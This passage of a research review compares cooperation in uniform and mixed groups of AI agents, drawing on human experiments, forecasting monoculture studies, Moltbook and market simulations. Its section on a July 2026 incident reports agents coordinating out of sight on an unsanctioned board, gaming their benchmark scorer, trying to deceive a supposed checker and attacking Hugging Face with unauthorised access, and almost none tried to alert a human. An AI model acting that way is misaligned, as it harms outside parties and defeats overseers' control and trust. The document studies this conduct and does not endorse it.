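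own contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

If everyone follows this rule and expects others to give what they gave last time, contributions fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, and settle at about 1.7. Everyone in this population is identical and nobody is a free rider, so contributions would fall even without free riders, although free riders speed up the decline. The real decline was slower because people revised their expectations only gradually.

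A decline in a mixed group is therefore not evidence that mixing caused it, as a uniform group might have declined as well.

This result is consistent with Gächter and Thöni's, even though replacing the students with identical average players hardly changed the simulations, whereas sorting real people made a large difference. Suppose half of a large population matches others exactly and half gives nothing. In a mixed group, the matchers see an average of half their own contribution, so they halve their contributions every round. Contributions also halve every round in a group of identical "average" players, who each give half of what the others gave. But if we sort the population so that matchers play together, they keep giving their full starting amount. A simulation with average players therefore cannot replace the uniform groups that a composition baseline requires.

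Copies of one language model could avoid this slow decline if they matched one another exactly, but they would also stay at a low level if they started there. Researchers can easily use the students' table to measure whether a given model matches fully or only in part, but they would need to repeat the measurement for each model and prompt.

### Punishment when two rules seem fair

Punishment helped Gächter and Thöni's random groups because everyone had the same number of tokens and the same return from the pool. In such a group, equal contributions produce equal earnings, so a person fined for giving less than the others can usually see why.

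In *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) studied groups of three in which one member was better off. In some groups, that member had 40 points and the others had 20. In others, everyone had 20 points, but for each point in the pool, the better-off member got back 0.75 points and the other two got 0.50 each. The members differed in their circumstances rather than their values or instructions, but those circumstances gave them reasons to favour different rules.

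In the group with unequal returns, one possible rule is that everyone should give the same amount. Another is that everyone should end up with the same earnings, which requires the favoured member to give twice as much as each of the others. Suppose the favoured member gives 15 points and the other two give 10 each. Under the first rule, the other two have each given 5 too little. Under the second, the favoured member has given 5 too little, because he or she should have given 20. If the favoured member fines one of the others, that person may see the fine as an offence and fine back. In a group with one agreed rule, the same fine would have corrected a free rider.

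Reuben and Riedl first asked 225 people who were not playing the game how much it would be fair for each group member to give. They largely agreed when the members were equal, but disagreed considerably when one member was better off. Another 210 people then played the game. Without punishment, differences between members mattered little, and contributions fell towards zero in all kinds of group.

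With punishment, many groups of every kind reached full contributions. The rest settled on rules that varied with the kind of group. When the richer member could contribute all 40 points, contributions became roughly proportional to wealth. When the researchers capped everyone's contribution at 20, the richer member gave no more than the others. Members with a higher return from the pool also gave about the same as the rest.

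People with unequal wealth mostly enforced the same rule, even where it favoured some of them, while people with unequal returns tended to enforce whichever rule benefited them. A group can therefore settle on a norm even when several are plausible, but agreement is harder when each rule clearly benefits some members.

In *Normative conflict and feuds* (2012), Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening let players answer a punishment with another punishment. Fines were much more likely to start a feud when members received different returns from the pool, and so had more than one plausible rule to appeal to. The threat of a feud helped to keep contributions up, but the cost of feuding cancelled the gain. According to Reuben and Riedl's summary of the results, mixed groups earned less than uniform ones because of the extra retaliation. The collaboration score alone would not have shown this loss.

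A feud requires a way to retaliate, which few experiments with language models provide. In Seyedin and colleagues' groups, only the elected manager could punish, so workers could vote the manager out but could not fine anyone. Stastny and colleagues' small learning agents did punish partners that followed a different idea of fairness, which shows that a feud does not require anger. A language model may lack the self-interest that led people to favour convenient rules, unless it is instructed to protect a user's earnings, as agents acting for different users often are.

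### How many dissenters it takes to change a convention

The naming game for AI agents follows an earlier experiment with people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and three co-authors recruited 194 people for ten online groups. Pairs of members repeatedly tried to give the same name to a picture and earned money when they succeeded. Once a group had settled on a name, participants planted by the researchers began to insist on another. The planted participants made up about 15% to 35% of a group.

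Groups with a minority below about 25% kept the old name, while minorities at or above that level won over most of the others. The threshold is approximate because only ten groups were spread across this range. It also depends on how many past partners people take into account. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the population insisted on a new name, about 10% of agents with a memory of five partners had met mostly dissenters, compared with only 1.4% if they remembered twelve. Experimenters set this memory directly in AI agents, which is one reason not to apply the 25% figure to them.

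Conventions outside the laboratory can also hold for a long time and then change quickly. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes how Chinese footbinding survived government efforts to end it that began in 1665, then disappeared within about 30 years from the 1910s. Families who gave it up risked their daughters' chances of marriage, whereas people in Centola's groups lost only a small payment when their names failed to match. Footbinding was also centuries old, while Centola's groups had used their names for only minutes. A threshold for changing an arbitrary name may be much too low for a norm that people enforce.

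AI agents whose prompts tell them to score points in the naming game have the same main incentive as people, which is to match most of their partners. But they usually have no reputation that would suffer if they changed sides.

### Storytelling among the Agta

The closest human counterpart to the story experiment comes from the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines whose stories often have a moral about cooperation or equality. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (Daniel Smith and co-authors, 2017) describes fieldwork with them. The researchers asked people in 18 camps who the good storytellers were, and had them play a game in which they could keep rice or give it to others in the camp. People gave more in camps with a larger share of skilled storytellers.

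The correlation doesn't show whether stories made these camps more generous. Cooperative camps may give people more time and reason to tell stories. Good storytellers may choose to live in generous camps, and generous people may have gathered around good storytellers, since the Agta preferred to live with them. Another factor, such as close kinship or stable membership, could encourage both storytelling and sharing. Researchers would have to assign storytellers or stories to camps at random to rule out these explanations.

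Großmann and colleagues did assign their stories at random, so their experiment gives stronger evidence about cause, though only for one language model. But each agent read a summary alone and played five anonymous rounds, so it lacked two reasons that people have to follow a story's example. People who listen together around a fire know that the others have heard the same story, and can expect them to remember it the next day. They also go on living together, so someone who keeps the rice may lose a reputation for generosity.

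The Agta study offers some support for the idea that stories promote cooperation. It offers no evidence that a mixture of stories undermines cooperation, because it does not compare camps that share one set of stories with camps whose members tell different ones.

### How closely language models match people

These human results may not apply to language models, which may behave differently from people in the same games. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared models with people on two networks, each with just over 600 players. Their comparison gives reason to doubt that the models behave like people, even Llama 4, whose average was closest.

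The agents matched people fairly well at the level of the whole group. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both populations. On a regular grid with fixed neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time and the agents 29%. The agents' individual decisions matched much less closely. Given what its neighbours had done, an agent's chance of cooperating differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points after it had cooperated and 22 points after it had defected.

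The agents also differed from one another less than people did, especially when the researchers changed everyone's neighbours each round. With changing neighbours on the grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.21 among people and 0.05 among agents. On an irregular network with fixed neighbours, the figures were 0.16 for people and 0.15 for agents. Even there, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that a crude model, in which every player cooperates at random with the same probability, matched the distribution of human cooperation rates better than the agents did. Giving the agents different personas made no important difference, and Qwen3-32B, another of the nine models, also varied less than people did.

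Gächter and Thöni could raise contributions by sorting students into groups because the students ranged from giving nothing to giving everything. Sorting several hundred copies of Llama 4 would produce groups that hardly differed, so the experiment would probably find no effect of composition. Agents from several companies could still show a large effect, because different models vary far more than copies of the same model.

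## Whether AI agents should share one set of values

One way to avoid trouble in mixed groups is to give all agents the same values. Another is to rely on rules that work even when values differ, such as limits on use, contracts and penalties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the ways groups of agents can go wrong. Shared values could reduce the first two, but they may also make agents better at collusion, which is cooperation at the expense of outsiders, as when sellers agree to keep prices high.

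### The case for common values

An agent that knows its partners want the same outcome can predict their actions and has little to bargain over, so it avoids deadlocks like the one in the two-plan game. Agents that trust one another also need fewer defences against exploitation, such as rules that end cooperation after a single mistake.

Agents with the same stated values can still have conflicting goals. Two copies of a model that each put their own user first will compete for the last table at a restaurant if both users want it. Shared values prevent this only if they rank outcomes for everyone involved, so that an assistant would sometimes give up the table to another user who needs it more. Companies may find such an assistant hard to sell.

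Shared values also prevent exploitation only if nearly everyone adopts them. A company whose agent quietly favoured its own user would gain at the others' expense, and other companies might copy it, just as simulated users copied selfish prompts that earned more. Someone would have to check each agent's values, and reading its instructions would not be enough, because the same cooperative wording produced very different strategies from Claude and Gemini.

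A more optimistic view is that there is a right answer for agents to agree on. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If ideal reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusions, sharing values need not mean imposing one group's preferences on the rest. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that we should not assume such agreement. Some disagreements persist even when people have education, information and time to think, and a developer who builds in one answer may coerce those who reject it.

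### Rules that work without agreement

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, observe that people live together without agreeing on much. Drivers follow traffic laws, and the losing side usually accepts a court's ruling. People may comply because they think the process is legitimate, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to it. Leibo and colleagues want AI agents to fit into such arrangements by behaving appropriately for each setting. Communities would help set the norms for the agents they use, and users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each hold some authority, so that no single agent or coalition could dominate.

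The overloaded service from the first section shows how a rule can replace agreement. If the service caps requests per user, greedy and restrained assistants can share it, whatever their users have asked for. Unlike a fine, a cap also works on agents that ignore incentives.

To enforce even a simple cap, the service must identify each agent's owner. Otherwise, one user could run ten assistants and get ten allowances. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools to attribute actions to agents and their owners, influence how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that such structures must operate independently of how each agent is built. It draws on two decades of research on software institutions, including AMELI, a system that mediates agents' interactions and applies sanctions in real time.

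Written rules cannot cover every case, so agents also need to recognise unwritten ones. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, and her co-authors have proposed a research agenda that combines this "normative competence" with institutions that agents can consult. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that an agent could detect norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. For example, if every assistant using a service leaves the last tenth of the service's capacity free, even though each could gain by using it, they are probably following a norm.

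*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes another proposal by Hadfield and co-authors, for institutions that give guidance on which AI behaviour is acceptable. In Bicchieri's terms, such institutions could give agents common expectations without common values. Knowing that others expect it to comply would be enough for an agent to follow a rule, even if it did not think the rule was right.

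The two sides partly agree. Leibo and colleagues accept that coexistence often depends on widely shared procedural norms and on condemning certain extreme acts, so they too want agents to have something in common. Every agent could even share the value "follow the norms of the place you are in." The two sides still disagree about how much agents must share beyond that minimum, and who decides.

Institutions also face the problems they are meant to solve, since companies can free ride on the policing of a platform. Leibo and colleagues describe this free riding in collective efforts to make AI safe, along with the related difficulty of getting anyone to go first. They also consider whether AI systems could become powerful enough to manipulate the feedback meant to correct them. They propose building decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, though this is more a goal than a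 method. The Singapore Consensus adds that existing institutions may not adapt fast enough.

Most of the evidence for institutions comes from human history. Few studies have tested them directly on language models, although an elected manager who could punish did keep mixed groups contributing. The proposals are also less independent than the number of papers suggests. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), on which Leibo and colleagues build, credits Hadfield as critical to most of its ideas.

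### When similar agents fail together

The strongest objection to giving agents the same values is that they may make the same mistake at the same time, especially if they are copies of one model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the study of this problem to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that each decision-maker can be right to adopt a shared scoring rule even though society ends up worse off than with less accurate but independent judges. Choosing a model can therefore be a social dilemma too, because when each company picks the best one available, all their agents have the same blind spots.

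Whether this harms a group depends on how many mistakes the group can tolerate. Suppose ten agents share a service, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a rule and overusing the service. The table compares agents that err independently with agents that all err together.

| The service fails if | Chance of failure, independent errors | Chance of failure, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One or more agents err | 40% | 5% |
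| Two or more err | 8.6% | 5% |
| Three or more err | 1.2% | 5% |
| Five or more err | less than 0.01% | 5% |

If a single mistake is fatal, a group does better when its agents make mistakes at the same time, because there are then fewer occasions on which any agent errs. If the group can tolerate two mistakes, it does better when its agents make them at different times. Diversity is therefore most useful in groups that can survive some mistakes.

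*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of a model are wrong on the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.68 on average, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The copies answered separately, so they were not influencing one another. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

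effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies could never raise that number above 1.5. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error, so the copies gained nothing detectable from trading with one another.

Models from different companies may still make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes. It also warns that some of the outcomes may have been in the training data.

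These correlations are much less alarming than they look, because they do not show by themselves that the three models' forecasts are related. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The same outcome is subtracted from every forecaster's forecast, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half the events happen, forecasters who independently pick a random number between 0% and 100% for each event will have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

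*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include. The figure for copies of one model has a related weakness, because copies might also fail together on questions that are hard for every model. Random guessing would not produce the figure, since it counts answers only as right or wrong.

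None of these studies measured cooperation. A correlation in forecasting errors doesn't show how often agents would misread the same rule or adopt the same harmful norm. Researchers could measure that by giving many models the same ambiguous rule for sharing a resource and recording which models overuse the resource.

### Learning with varied partners

Diversity might also help agents while they learn. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained small learning agents in two games where the players' interests partly conflicted. They gave each agent a "social value orientation", a preference about how to divide rewards between itself and others. Agents from populations with varied orientations seemed to perform better and learn more general strategies than agents from uniform ones.

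*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) continued this work with learning agents. More recent research, such as the Concordia contest and *Learning to Negotiate*, uses language models.

A developer could train agents among selfish, generous and stubborn partners and still release only agents that share one set of values. The 2020 result supports training with varied partners to prepare agents for meeting others, but it does not show that a population of deployed agents cooperates better if its members differ.

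### Collective conduct in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

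The group was nearly uniform. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and all or nearly all had started with tasks from the same benchmark. Many of the tasks were impossible, which gave the agents the common aim of finding a way to cheat the program that scored them.

These agents cooperated more than most of the groups in the experiments described earlier. The investigators noticed no free riding. Agents posted findings that did not help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that risked making them fail. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it, but apparently decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

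The agents used all this cooperation to cheat on a test, and they harmed an outside company. The group would have scored high on collaboration, which is a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of good behaviour. Agents that share values are safe only if those values are good or if something outside the group restrains the agents.

Yet similar agents did not all behave the same way. One judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using its unauthorised access but held back from rebooting or deleting the company's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

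The two models may also have differed in how often their agents joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for about 10% of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for use of the board, but only about 5% of the attackers. If these rough figures are comparable, Sol agents on the board were about half as likely to join the attack as agents running on the internal model. The investigators do not make this comparison, and the difference might arise only because Sol agents stopped running earlier.

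Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board within hours of an early success. This looks like the tipping points in the naming game, but the agents were all reading the same news, and copies of one model may respond to news in the same way without influencing one another. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Agents still likely had some influence on one another. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then continued, partly because its peers were taking part.

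The agents in the incident also shared a large error. They believed the scoring program would check how they had found their answers, and they spent days trying to deceive it, but OpenAI was not using any such check. The belief came from a research paper about the benchmark, so a group of different models that had read the same paper might have made the same mistake.

The agents often understood one another's very short messages immediately, perhaps, the investigators suggest, because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. But they still overwrote shared files, and one accidentally impersonated another. To manage these problems, they developed rules for holding and vetoing actions, and later a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them. Even agents with nearly the same model and aim needed something like institutions, though they designed these to serve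 their own project.

*We're now relying on AI to police AI* (*Mother Jones*, 2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who found the agents' focus on collective effort over individual goals especially striking. This focus may not reflect the agents' values. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, and agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

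The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they provide little evidence about the many thousands that did not. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and they warn that its account may be too favorable to the agents or make them seem better coordinated than they were.

### Norms on an agent-only platform

Moltbook is a Reddit-like site where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. It had more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Its agents have many different owners, so it should be closer to a mixed population than OpenAI's test was.

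Researchers disagree about whether AI agents influence one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents ignored feedback and did not react to those they interacted with, and that their writing seemed to depend on their underlying model or first prompt.

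Both findings could be partly right, since agents might copy a community's format without changing what they say. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that much of the activity on Moltbook only imitates the surface of human social media.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) studied posts that tell other agents to do something. Posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely to draw replies that enforced a norm, such as warnings. The paper suggests that agents were starting to regulate one another. But companies train many models to object to risky instructions in any setting. A researcher could tell a social norm from a trained habit by showing the same post to the same agents outside Moltbook. If they object just as often there, the community isn't causing the objections. The study also had no record of what agents did after reading the replies,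 so the warnings may have had no effect.

Observers of Moltbook rarely know an agent's values or instructions, and sometimes cannot be sure that an agent wrote a post. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, which described Moltbook in the report's title as a network that "any human can control". No one can calculate a composition baseline without knowing what kinds of agents are in a community. The agents in a friendly community might share values, have similar instructions from their owners, or have nothing to fight over. An agent also gives up almost nothing by posting, unlike when it gives away tokens or limits its use of a shared service.

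The platform's operator could learn much more than outside observers. If it recorded each agent's model and instructions, and randomly varied which replies each agent saw, it could separate the influence of other agents from the effect of similar prompts.

### Markets with several models

Researchers who simulate markets know which model each agent uses, but few compare mixed groups with uniform ones. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. Customers came close to the best possible outcome when their agents could easily find suitable businesses, though results varied more among open-source models. This suggests that outcomes depend on the search system, a kind of institution, as well as on the agents.

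*Toolflation* (2026) created 20 markets where agents sold software tools to coding agents and could rewrite their tools' descriptions between rounds. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as sellers, but all ten sellers in each market used the same model. The results therefore don't show how sellers behave in markets that mix models.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested uniform groups of sellers, all running on GPT-4.1 or all on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and mixed groups of three GPT sellers and two Claude sellers. The baseline for the mixed groups is three-fifths of the all-GPT price plus two-fifths of the all-Claude price. If mixed sellers charge less than this, diversity has made collusion harder. The sellers would have failed to cooperate, but buyers would benefit, so whether agents should share values depends partly on whose interests we count.

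Deployed agents may not stay mixed if they can choose their partners. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies pricing by firms that use different models, cites a finding by Papachristou and Yuan that language models tend to form links with models like themselves. Such sorting could protect cooperative agents from free riders, as it did in the simulated networks described earlier. It would also group agents that have the same blind spots.
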